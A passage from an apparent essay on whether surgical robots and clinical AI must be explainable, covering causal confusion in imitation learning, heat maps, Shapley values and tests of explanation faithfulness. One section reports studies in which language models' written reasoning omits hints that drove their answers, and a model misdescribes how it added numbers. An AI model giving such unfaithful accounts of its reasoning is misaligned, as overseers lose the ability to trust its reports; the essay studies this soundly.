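
1. A system can learn a wrong rule that its test scores hide.
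2. Clinicians know enough to recognise the rule as wrong.
3. An explanation would show them the rule.
4. Whoever answers for the patient must be able to check what the system has learned.

The argument depends on all of these premises. If test scores reflected every problem, testing would be enough, and there would be little point in showing clinicians the learned rules if they couldn't recognise a bad one.

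Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether AI in medicine has to be explainable. They found no consensus, and no trend towards one over the six years the publications covered. Most of the debate concerns tools that help doctors diagnose or predict, so its conclusions need some adjustment to apply to surgical robots.

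### Wrong rules behind good scores

The standard example comes from pneumonia. In the mid-1990s a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recall that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so a model that guesses scores 0.5.)

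The project also trained a less accurate model made of written rules that people could read. One of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule to send asthmatics home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

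The test scores couldn't reveal this, because the patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data. A model that rated asthmatics as low-risk was therefore right about them and scored better. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that such a model is correct for an insurer and needs repair only if doctors will base treatment on it. So a "wrong rule" in the first premise has to mean a rule that is wrong for the intended use, which a score calculated from old records can't show.

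The project chose logistic regression for use on patients, although it had learned the asthma pattern too, because anyone could correct it by changing a single weight. The researchers could also have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatics or removing asthma from the inputs. But they worried that they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. This is a better reason for wanting explanations than asthma itself, because people can test for a rule without an explanation only if they already suspect it.

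Caruana and colleagues later found more rules of this kind. They trained an interpretable model on records of 14,199 patients, each described by 46 features:

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *y* is whether the patient died, and *g* converts the expected value of *y* to a scale on which contributions add up. Each *f*ⱼ is a graph of how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model consists of 56 such graphs and heat maps, which a doctor can go through one by one. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on this work. Asthma again appeared to be protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest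 pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes similar problems with medical images. In work by DeGrave and colleagues, some models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays had taken shortcuts, relying on the patient's position or on the letter "R" that marks the right side of the picture. Abgrall and colleagues also describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign that the patient was about to die. Presumably a priest comes because somebody already expects a death, so the visit results from the judgment that the model was supposed to make.

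Imitation learning is especially prone to this sort of mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the dashboard is visible to its camera, the network may learn to brake when the brake light comes on, since the light and the braking always go together in the recordings. But the light comes on because the driver brakes. When the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light doesn't brake when it should. If its view of the dashboard were blocked, the network would have to learn to brake in response to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

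In general, the expert's action *A*ᵗ at each moment *t* depends on some parts of what the camera shows and not on others. The irrelevant parts can still be correlated with *A*ᵗ, because both depend on what happened a moment earlier, including the expert's previous action. The correlation holds while the expert is in control, so it also holds in recordings researchers set aside for testing. It can fail once the policy takes over and its own actions determine what the camera shows next.

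To demonstrate this, de Haan and colleagues added a small number to the screen of some Atari games to show the player's previous action. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings more accurately than the policy that did not, but played worse. They also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who used a realistic driving simulator to compare a policy that received the car's recent positions with one that did not.

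| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity; lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely, so they would be weak evidence on their own, but the policy with the worse prediction score did better on all three driving measures.

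*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a widespread form of causal confusion in which the misleading cue is the expert's own previous action. The jaw-closing shortcut in the rabbit appendix study is a surgical example. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as common and tries to reduce it by training policies with data on where a human was looking. This idea is attractive for surgery because a surgeon's gaze would supply a little of the reasoning that a recording of her hand movements leaves out.

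An obvious objection is that only a weak test would miss these rules. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) observe in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that causally confused policies have low error on recorded data but perform badly when they are in control. A trial in which the robot operates should therefore expose such policies. SRT-H passed such a trial, and it probably would not have completed eight procedures by merely repeating its previous movements.

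The objection is partly right. A realistic trial will catch any wrong rule that causes trouble under the trial's conditions, but it will miss a rule that relies on a coincidence shared by all the trial cases, such as the cystic duct always being the tube on the left.

This could injure a patient, though nobody has reported such a case. Suppose a future robot dissects the tissue around the gallbladder and decides when to start clipping. In the training recordings, surgeons rinsed the area with saline once they were satisfied that they had identified the cystic duct. Rinsed tissue shines, and the policy learns to clip when the tissue shines. In the trials, an assistant rinses at the usual moment and every operation succeeds. Then, in a later operation, a small vessel bleeds early, the assistant rinses the blood away, and the robot clips the nearest tube before anyone has identified it. The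 shine plays the same role as the brake light, because in the recordings it resulted from the surgeon's decision to clip.

### Whether surgeons would recognise the rule

A surgeon would object at once if she learned that a robot clips whenever the tissue shines. Doctors could object to the asthma rule just as quickly because it was in terms they used every day. A movement policy, however, takes in pixels and outputs small displacements, rotations and jaw angles. No surgeon learned to operate in those terms, and none could say whether turning the instrument by two degrees is the right response to a particular array of pixels.

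Surgeons know how to judge an operation. *Development of Surgical Error Reduction System (SERS) for Laparoscopic Appendectomy* is a study protocol in which two consultant surgeons, first trained in human-factors research, watch unedited videos of appendix removals and mark every departure from a written blueprint. The blueprint comes from an analysis of ten operations and includes acceptable variations in technique. Even so, the protocol notes that not every departure will lead to harm. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* describes how to draw up such standards. Researchers interview experts, typically more than 15, about what good and bad performance looks like at each step, which errors they have made or seen, and which step matters most to the patient. The interviews should take three to six months.

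With enough preparation, surgeons could evaluate a robot's performance on video. But to audit what the robot learned, they would have to evaluate the rule it follows, and video shows only what the policy did in the situations that arose. A hundred recordings of the hypothetical robot clipping the correct duct would satisfy any panel of surgeons without showing them what rule it used to identify the duct.

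Asking the expert a few well-chosen questions, one of de Haan and colleagues' remedies for causal confusion, may be a way around this. They train a network that can act on many different assumptions about which parts of the input matter. With *n* parts, there are 2ⁿ such assumptions. The software then looks for the situations in which these assumptions lead to the most different actions, and the expert says what she would do in them. For the hypothetical robot, one such situation would be shining tissue around a duct that nobody has dissected. A surgeon could easily say what she would do there without knowing anything about pixels. On their test problems, the method needed far fewer answers from the expert than a standard alternative.

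Those problems were much simpler than surgery, though. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* notes that the researchers had deliberately added the misleading cue to simplified environments. The method also needs a way to separate the image into meaningful parts, such as the shine of the tissue and the position of the tubes, before anyone can vary them.

Medical knowledge is sometimes not enough to interpret a model, even when every feature has a name. The pneumonia model's data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Apparently the hospitals had treated these rates as normal and recorded them as zero, the value entered for 91% of patients. The model's graph for heart rate was flat across that range, as if differences within it had no effect on risk. To interpret the graph, a doctor would need to know how people had filled in the records.

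Someone auditing a surgical policy would need to know the equivalent facts about the demonstrations. Rudzicz and Saqur (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*, mention that software for analysing operations may go wrong if its developers ignore whether the surgeon is right- or left-handed. A right-handed surgeon who watched a robot approach every tube from the right might see nothing odd, although the habit could be bad for a patient whose anatomy calls for a different approach.

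Clinicians may also object to rules that are sound. Abgrall and colleagues note that a factor can improve a model's predictions without having a clear causal link to the outcome. The philosopher Alex John London, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, describes medicine's knowledge of causes as still "in its infancy". This is a reason to be careful about a doctor's sense that a rule must be wrong.

This is less of a problem for gallbladder surgery than for the treatment of many diseases. Surgeons know which tube carries the bile and what happens if they cut the wrong one, and they are far more certain of this than anyone is of how antidepressants work. They are less certain about technique. If a robot holds the tissue at an angle that no surgeon would use, the angle may be a mistake or an improvement, and surgeons could learn which only from the results. So the second premise is plausible for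 rules about anatomy or the order of steps, provided that someone can put them into words, but doubtful for the details of movement.

### What an explanation would have to show

The argument requires explanations to be faithful, meaning that they accurately describe what produced the output. Some of what the argument requires is clear without answering the difficult technical question of how faithfully any method can explain an opaque model.

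The explanation would have to identify the feature that mattered as well as its location. A coloured patch over the cystic duct might show which part of the image had influenced the hypothetical robot, but it would not show whether the robot had recognised the duct or only responded to the shine on it. Ranking the inputs may not help either. O'Sullivan and colleagues call for explainable surgical robots but doubt that showing the most heavily weighted inputs would be enough for a network with many layers, since those weights affect the decision only indirectly.

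The explanation would also have to describe how the policy behaves in general. Mishra separates explanations of a single output from explanations of a model's overall behaviour, and an audit before the first operation needs the second kind. A truthful account of one successful clip might leave the surgeon with no idea what the robot would do after a bleed. The explanation would also have to include rules that nobody had asked about, because such rules were the reason the neural networks were not used on pneumonia patients.

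The pneumonia case is poor evidence that explanations of opaque models can let doctors audit what those models learned. The researchers found the asthma rule in a model they could read and inferred that the neural networks had learned it too. They were probably right, but they had used the readable model to audit the data, without looking inside the networks.

A surgical team could do something similar without waiting for better explanations. Anyone who reads that the first target in the SRT-H recordings is the "left tube" can suspect that the policy has learned to go left, and engineers can then test for this. Pfrommer and colleagues have a method that varies the starting conditions, which the experimenter is free to choose, to identify features that accompany the expert's actions without causing them. They tried it only on two simple control problems, but the same idea applies to surgery.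 A team could rinse the tissue before the robot starts, or leave it dry, and see whether the timing of the clip changes. Tests of cutting policies on gallbladders with the duct and artery swapped took much the same approach. Each of these tests depends on someone first suspecting the right thing, however, and a useful explanation would raise suspicions people did not already have.

### Justification or proven reliability

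The fourth premise is moral, and its best-known opponent is London. In a 2019 paper, he argued that doctors have always relied on treatments without understanding how they work, and that rigorous testing is often a better guide than the theories offered to explain the results. He warned that if doctors prefer a less accurate model because they can understand it, some patients will suffer avoidable harm. Durán and Jongsma (2021) and McCoy and colleagues (2022) also hold that proven reliability is enough. Defenders of the premise follow the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wanted to make explainability a fifth principle of biomedical ethics, alongside autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice.

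Those on London's side often argue that doctors prescribe paracetamol and metformin without fully understanding how they work. Another paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote adds that this is true even of an operation, gastric bypass for obesity. Critics reply that drug trial results usually carry over to ordinary hospitals, whereas a learned model may fail in another hospital in the same city. They give the example of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

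Blackman and Veerapen think this is a complaint about data and testing that explanations would not resolve. A doctor can compare her patient's age and ethnicity with those of the people in the training data, much as she would with a drug trial. A model can also be wrong even when its explanation sounds sensible.

This seems a good answer for diagnosis, but a surgeon would find the comparison harder to make. The important facts about a gallbladder patient include how inflamed the tissue is and where the artery branches, and some of these become visible only after the operation begins. By then, the surgeon can only choose whether to let the robot continue.

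Blackman and Veerapen also limit their conclusion to cases where a doctor considers the model's output together with other evidence and then decides. They complain that many people who demand explanations confuse unexplainable AI with automated decisions, and they find the arguments against *autonomous* opaque systems compelling. Abgrall and colleagues report a similar condition, that an opaque model may serve as a "co-pilot" if the clinician can independently confirm that it is right.

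A supervised surgical robot falls somewhere between the two. If it waited for the surgeon to confirm the target before every clip, it would be fairly close to the tools Blackman and Veerapen accept. If it carries on unless she stops it, it is closer to the systems they warn against.

Proving that a surgical robot is reliable would also take a very long time. Rudzicz and Saqur use the example of thyroid removal, which permanently damages a nerve of the voice box or the glands that control calcium in only 1–2% of operations. They say it could take thousands of operations to confirm that a new method had halved these risks. Researchers would need about 2,300 operations with each method, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. They would need about 3,000 consecutive operations without an injury to show with 95% confidence that a robot injures fewer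 than one patient in a thousand. If the makers retrained the policy halfway through, the researchers might have to start again.

People who think that reliability is enough therefore have no grounds yet for trusting a robot such as SRT-H. In their view, evidence of reliability would justify its routine use in hospitals, but somebody has to decide whether it should operate on its first patient long before that evidence exists. Any information about what the policy has learned is more valuable at that stage than it will be after ten thousand operations.

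The engineers' view is that good average results excuse some unexplained failures. O'Sullivan and colleagues suspect that this view comes from industries where manufacturers are used to absorbing the cost of product failures. They add that success may make people less tolerant of failure. Car owners now expect reliability that few people expected for most of the twentieth century, and if robots usually do well, each failure is more likely to attract scrutiny.

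A good average can also conceal harm to a subset of patients. Suppose that surgeons injure 40 of every 10,000 gallbladder patients: 35 of the 9,500 with ordinary anatomy and 5 of the 500 with unusual anatomy. A robot injures 10 of the first group and 15 of the second. It causes fewer injuries overall, 25 instead of 40, but triples the risk for patients with unusual anatomy. If the hospital used the robot for patients with ordinary anatomy and surgeons for the others, there would be only 15 injuries. Even an engineer who cares only about the total should therefore want to know which patients the robot fails, whether from an explanation or from testing the robot on each group separately.

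It is less clear that an explanation would help the patient on the table much. The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* summarises an argument by Pierce and colleagues that accuracy is a sufficient basis for treating the current patient, and that the most compelling reason to want explanations is to improve future care. Patients may well agree, as Abgrall and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public valued accuracy above explainability in medical situations, such as diagnosing a stroke, but had the opposite preference in criminal justice. The Hypotension Prediction Index, an opaque tool already used during operations, forecasts a dangerous fall in blood pressure from the shape of the pulse wave in an artery, and has no straightforward physiological explanation.

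Reasons can still help people to act. Rudzicz and Saqur describe software that warns of low blood oxygen during surgery and lists the factors behind each warning, some of which the anaesthetist can change. With the software, people anticipated 30% of these episodes, up from 15%. It provided predictions and reasons together, so it is unclear how much the reasons contributed.

The duty in the fourth premise is therefore easier to defend if "check" has a broad meaning. A surgeon who lets a robot operate should be able to find out whether anyone has tested it on patients like hers and, if it failed, how. London could accept this, but he rejects a further duty to know why the policy works. The case for that further duty is strongest where there has been little testing or the patient is unlike anyone in the tests.

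### The charge of a double standard

Surgeons cannot fully explain their own skill either. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a paper on training staff to revive newborn babies, cites research in which medical experts typically left out about 70% of the critical decisions when they described a procedure to novices. Most of the knowledge they left out was unconscious.

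Cognitive task analysis can recover some of it. An interviewer takes an expert through a task step by step and prompts her for anything she has missed. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, report that the military and aviation used the technique successfully before surgeons adopted it. According to the neonatal paper, experts in one assessment of surgical teaching described 22% more steps with prompting than without. The two percentages come from different studies and measure different things, but a gain of 22% suggests that experts may leave a good deal unsaid even after careful questioning.

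Hospitals let these surgeons operate anyway because of their training and results. Abgrall and colleagues make the same point about intensive care, where doctors decide whom to admit partly by intuition. They report that some authors think nobody should demand more explanation from an AI system than from the person it would replace.

Part of the reply is that a surgeon's unspoken skill is easier to trust than a policy's. She was supervised for years by people who see as she does and know the same anatomy, and her mistakes tend to be ones that other surgeons have seen before. Supervisors would quickly stop a trainee who clipped whatever was shining, but a policy could have this habit for years without anyone thinking to look for it. A policy's faults can also affect more patients, because every robot running the same parameters shares them, while a surgeon's bad habit affects only her own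 patients.

Defenders of opaque systems can point out that engineers can show a policy the same scene a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and see exactly when its response changes. Nobody could do that with a surgeon, who would get tired, remember the earlier scenes and guess the purpose of the test.

The charge of a double standard is fair when people demand an explanation for every movement a robot makes, since no surgeon could say why she turned her wrist by a particular amount. The charge is much less convincing when they demand an explanation for the few steps that nobody can undo. Surgeons leave things out when they teach, but they have defined what they must see before they clip a tube, and they call it the critical view of safety. Colleagues can ask a surgeon whether she had that view before she placed the clip. Asking whether a robot's decision to clip depends on the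 same view applies a standard that surgeons already apply to each other.

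## How far an opaque model can be explained

To learn whether a policy's decision to clip depends on the critical view of safety, somebody has to find out what happens inside a neural network. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguishes three forms of opacity in algorithms that filter spam or score credit. A company may keep its algorithm secret, or people who want to understand it may lack the technical training. An algorithm can also be too complex for anyone to follow, because it combines a huge number of variables and gets its settings from mathematical optimisation.

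A manufacturer could end the secrecy around a surgical robot by publishing its parameters and training data, and a surgeon who lacks the technical training could take a course or ask an engineer. Neither step would make the model less complex. The engineers who built SRT-H have its parameters and the necessary training, but they can't interpret the policy either. One reason, according to McDermid and colleagues, is that a model may not use the features a person would use, so it could be hard to interpret even if people could inspect it. Some image classifiers, for example, change their answer when someone adds noise too faint for people to see.

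Explanation methods are meant to reduce the complexity. They may also help untrained people a little by turning numbers into a picture. They do not reduce secrecy, and some of them need the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot use those methods if the manufacturer withholds the parameters.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Suppose a network takes an endoscope image and returns a score *S* for "cystic duct". For each pixel *x*ᵢ, software calculates the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter and the others stay the same. The gradient is 2 if brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score from 0.70 to 0.72, and 0 if brightening it doesn't change the score. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, and the software shows the pixels with large gradients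 in bright colours.

Maps of single pixels tend to be noisy. A method called Grad-CAM produces smoother ones, and Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of explainable AI in surgery, describe it as widely adopted in systems that analyse surgical images. Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network, which holds a set of coarse grids *A*ᵏ, each responding to some pattern in the image:

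αₖ = average of ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ over the grid; map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

The weight αₖ measures how strongly the score depends on grid *k*. The method sums the weighted grids, discards negative values and stretches the result over the original picture.

A movement policy outputs several numbers rather than a single score, so the user has to choose which number to explain before drawing a map. The map for closing the jaws may look quite different from the map for moving left.

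Gradients also measure only the effect of small changes. If the hypothetical robot that clips when the tissue shines needs a certain amount of shine, and the scene contains far more, dimming any one pixel slightly would not change its decision. All the gradients would then be zero, and the map would be blank even over the shine that made the robot clip.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, they divide an output among the inputs. The share of input *i* is

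φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set *S*, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The result is the average change in the output when *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs.

Suppose the output is a robot's readiness to clip, on a scale from 0 to 1. Input A is the shine on the tissue and input B is the sight of two exposed tubes. The output is 0.1 with neither input, 0.4 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.8 with both.

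| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The shares add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.8. A surgeon who saw them would have good reason to worry, because the shine contributes more to the rise than the dissection does.

But she could not tell from these shares what the robot would do with only one of the inputs. Suppose a second robot's output is 0.55 with the shine alone and 0.35 with the exposed tubes alone, and otherwise the same as the first robot's. The shine then adds 0.45 in either order and the tubes add 0.25, so the two robots have identical Shapley values. If both robots clip once the output passes 0.5, the first clips only when both inputs are present, while the second clips on the shine alone. The second robot could therefore injure a patient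 if an assistant has just rinsed away some blood and left the tissue shiny.

Calculating the values exactly is impractical for more than a few inputs. The 46 patient features in the pneumonia model would give about 70 trillion combinations, so software estimates the values from a sample of them, and for images it groups pixels into patches. Someone also has to decide what it means for an input to be missing. Painting a patch of the image grey removes the tube, but it also adds a grey square of a kind absent from the training images, which may itself change the output.

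LIME, a related method, varies the inputs around one case and fits a simple model to the results. Lopes and colleagues warn that its explanations can be unstable because they depend on how one varies the inputs.

### From one output to an operation

A heat map or a set of Shapley values explains one output at one moment. SRT-H's upper network issues an instruction every three seconds, so explaining its instructions alone would take 400 heat maps for a twenty-minute operation, more than anyone could study. Even someone who studied them all might miss the cause of an error. Suppose the clip applier drifts to the right and a few seconds later closes around the wrong tube. The heat map for the moment of closing may correctly show that the policy responded to the tube in front of the applier. But the mistake was the earlier drift, which changed the camera's view. A gradient can't trace the error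 back to the drift, because the drift affected the later output through the robot's arms, the patient's tissue and the camera, which are all outside the network.

A surgeon would probably want to know why the robot chose this tube rather than the other. McDermid and colleagues report that people generally prefer such contrastive explanations, and that explanation methods can approximate them to some degree. If a classifier scores both tubes, one can draw a map of the difference between the scores. SRT-H's lower network does not score the tubes, so no such map can be drawn. Lopes and colleagues add that many methods can handle only one type of input, whereas modern surgery combines video, instrument movements and readings from the patient.

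O'Sullivan and colleagues doubted that the most heavily weighted inputs would explain a network with many layers, and a small example shows why. Suppose input 1 feeds a hidden unit with a weight of 10, and that unit feeds the output with a weight of 0.01. Input 2 feeds another hidden unit with a weight of 1, and that unit feeds the output with a weight of 5. Ranking the inputs by their first weights would put input 1 on top, although input 2 has fifty times the effect on the output (1 × 5 = 5, against 10 × 0.01 = 0.1).

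Gradient methods avoid this mistake because they multiply the weights along each path and add up the products. But O'Sullivan and colleagues' doubt still applies in another form. Networks like these switch many of their units on or off depending on all the inputs together, so the calculation is valid only for the current image. After the camera moves, other units may be active and the same tube may have a different influence. Even a correct list of influential inputs is therefore a poor guide to what the policy would do in the next frame, and a worse one to what it would do in the next patient.

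### Testing for faithfulness

A convincing explanation may not reflect how the model actually produced its output, so people have to check it by experiment. They usually change the model or the input and see whether the explanation and the output change as they should.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. This erases what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but guided backpropagation, which produces sharp and attractive maps, gave much the same ones after the later layers had been randomized. In a second test, the team trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and some methods again produced maps similar to those from networks trained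 on the correct labels. Some of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which outlines objects without a trained model.

Passing these tests is only weak evidence that a saliency map is accurate. A map can change when the network's learned weights are randomised and still be wrong about what the intact network was doing.

Researchers then tested saliency maps on chest X-rays, though this evidence comes from diagnosis rather than surgery. Arun and colleagues (2021) checked whether eight methods located the abnormality, changed their maps when the network's parameters were randomized, and gave consistent maps when the network was retrained or its design was changed. Every method failed at least one check. Saporta and colleagues (2022) found that all seven methods they tested were worse than radiologists at marking where the disease was, although Grad-CAM generally did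 best. The gap was widest for small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes, so the maps may also do poorly on structures as small as the cystic duct.

However, a map can be faithful to the network without locating the disease. For the COVID-19 models that relied on the letter "R" in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map would have highlighted the letter, and a radiologist would have marked it as wrong. Comparing maps with radiologists' drawings therefore does not show whether the map or the network was at fault. The randomisation tests avoid this problem because they do not assume that the network relied on the right part of the image.

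As of December 2025, Lopes and colleagues still described pixel-level maps as noisy and held that faithfulness and stability must be established separately, whatever the underlying model. They found the most rigorous evidence for explanation methods in radiology, pathology and ophthalmology, and much less in emergency surgery, trauma and complex cancer surgery. Yet the same review claims that heat maps laid over laparoscopic video let surgeons understand *why* instruments target a particular structure, which goes beyond what the tests support. McDermid and colleagues warn that people will place unjustified trust in a system if its makers present an explanation as more rigorous or complete than it is.

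### Reasons in words

Language models can explain their answers in words, as surgeons do. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether such explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), and their explanations were plausible but almost never mentioned this pattern.

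*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied a similar method to models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a note giving the supposed answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse.

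Another Anthropic study of 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, directly compared a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. A smaller Claude model added 36 and 59 by combining two internal routes, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught at school. The model had learned how people describe adding, but that description did not match the way it had learned to add.

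METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints that took several steps of reasoning to use. This time the models nearly always wrote those steps down. Written reasoning appears more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer than when it could reach the answer without it. A movement policy that responds to each new image with a couple of seconds of motion has little need to write anything. If its makers trained it to add "because this tube enters the gallbladder" each time it placed a clip, the sentence might only repeat the usual textbook explanation for that step.

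SRT-H's sub-task instructions are more firmly connected to its movements, because the lower network receives the instruction as an input. Engineers can test the connection by replacing "clip the duct" with another phrase, keeping the images the same, and comparing the requested movements. If the movements change, the phrase helps to produce them and is a faithful description of the step, though not a reason for it.

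The connection can be weaker, as in a recent robot that holds the surgeon's camera. In *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) divided surgical videos into events, such as an instrument pulling on tissue or smoke obscuring the view. Software grouped events in which the camera had responded alike, and each group became a named strategy. The groups matched surgeons' own interpretation of the events fairly well, with a purity of 0.81 out of a possible 1. A model that processes images and text then learned to output a strategy and, for each of six directions of movement, whether to go forwards, go backwards or stay still. On silicone models and pig tissue, the robot's error in centring the view was about 35% lower than that of junior surgeons, and its picture shook 62% less.

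A surgeon can read the name of the strategy, which is more than most camera robots offer. But the strategy and the direction of movement come from separate output layers of the same network. The network could output a sensible strategy that is not the reason for the camera's movement, and Zhou and colleagues' measurements of centring and shaking would not reveal this.

### Looking inside a robot model

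Researchers can study the network's internal activity instead of asking the model for reasons. Some have tried this with vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on networks that already process pictures and text.

Lu and colleagues (2025) used probes on OpenVLA, an openly available model of this type. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict a fact about the scene, such as whether an object is on a plate, from the activity in one layer of the network. On simulated pick-and-place tasks, the probes were right about objects and the robot's actions more than 90% of the time in most layers. A surgical team could train a probe to distinguish the cystic duct from the artery, using images in which the duct is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. If the probe failed, the team would have some reason to suspect that the policy had learned only to choose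 the structure on the left. If it succeeded, the policy would contain the information needed to tell the two apart, but might not use it when choosing an action.

To show that a policy uses an internal feature, researchers have to change that feature and see whether the policy's behaviour changes. In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, Häon and colleagues (2025) looked for internal units associated with words such as "fast" or "up". When they increased the activity of those units as the robot ran, its movements changed accordingly, in simulation and on a physical arm. This is better evidence than a heat map because the researchers predicted how the robot's behaviour would change and tested that prediction.

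The method also falls well short of an audit. "Up" and "fast" are much simpler concepts than "the duct that joins the gallbladder". Because the method finds units by their relation to words, it needs a policy built on a language model and will miss anything the network has learned that has no word. The shine on rinsed tissue may be one example. Finding the units for a rule that somebody already suspects is hard, and an auditor would also want to know that there were no others.

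### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the opaque version. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones. She also objects that heat maps show which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. In one of her examples, the map explaining why a picture might show a husky looks almost the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute.

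Her argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a model's outputs using a different method, and weaker against those that only leave things out. For example, "This robot never clips until it has seen both tubes" could be true of a policy without reproducing any of its movements, and it would be well worth knowing.

Rudin's second claim is that interpretable models usually lose little or no accuracy. A few simple rules about age, sex and previous offences predict whether someone will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system whose makers keep its workings secret. The interpretable pneumonia model, which is as accurate as the old neural networks, is further evidence for her claim. In both cases, however, people had already organised the data into a table of named features. Rudin recognises that images are harder, and for these she favours networks that compare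 parts of a new picture with stored examples. Nobody has yet written an interpretable model that turns endoscope images into the movements of a clip applier. Her advice is easier to follow for higher-level decisions about what the robot does next.

### Planners made of rules

A group at the University of Verona has built such planners for surgical robots. In *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery*, Ginesi, Meli and colleagues (2020) used a da Vinci Research Kit, the laboratory version of the da Vinci robot, to perform a training exercise for surgeons in which coloured rings are placed on pegs of the same colour. The robot's two arms share the work, and an arm that can reach a ring but not its peg has to pass the ring to the other arm.

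The planner consists of rules in formal logic. An arm may grasp a ring only if the arm is at the ring. It may not place a ring on an occupied peg, and it must lift a ring clear of its peg before carrying it away. The rules also list the effects of each action. After a grasp, for instance, the ring is in the arm's hand. The software checks which actions the rules allow, works out what each would change, and searches for the shortest sequence that puts every reachable ring on its peg.

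In one trial, other rings occupied the coloured pegs, so the robot first moved a ring to a spare grey peg, a step nobody had programmed. An engineer could still explain the move completely, since the rules forbade the direct route and this was the shortest alternative. When the robot failed to grasp the yellow ring, the software detected the failure and made a new plan. Planning took 0.1 to 0.13 seconds in the three test scenes and 1.8 seconds in the hardest case. Requiring the planner to prefer the nearest ring raised the hardest case to 8.6 seconds, a delay that could matter if a patient were bleeding.

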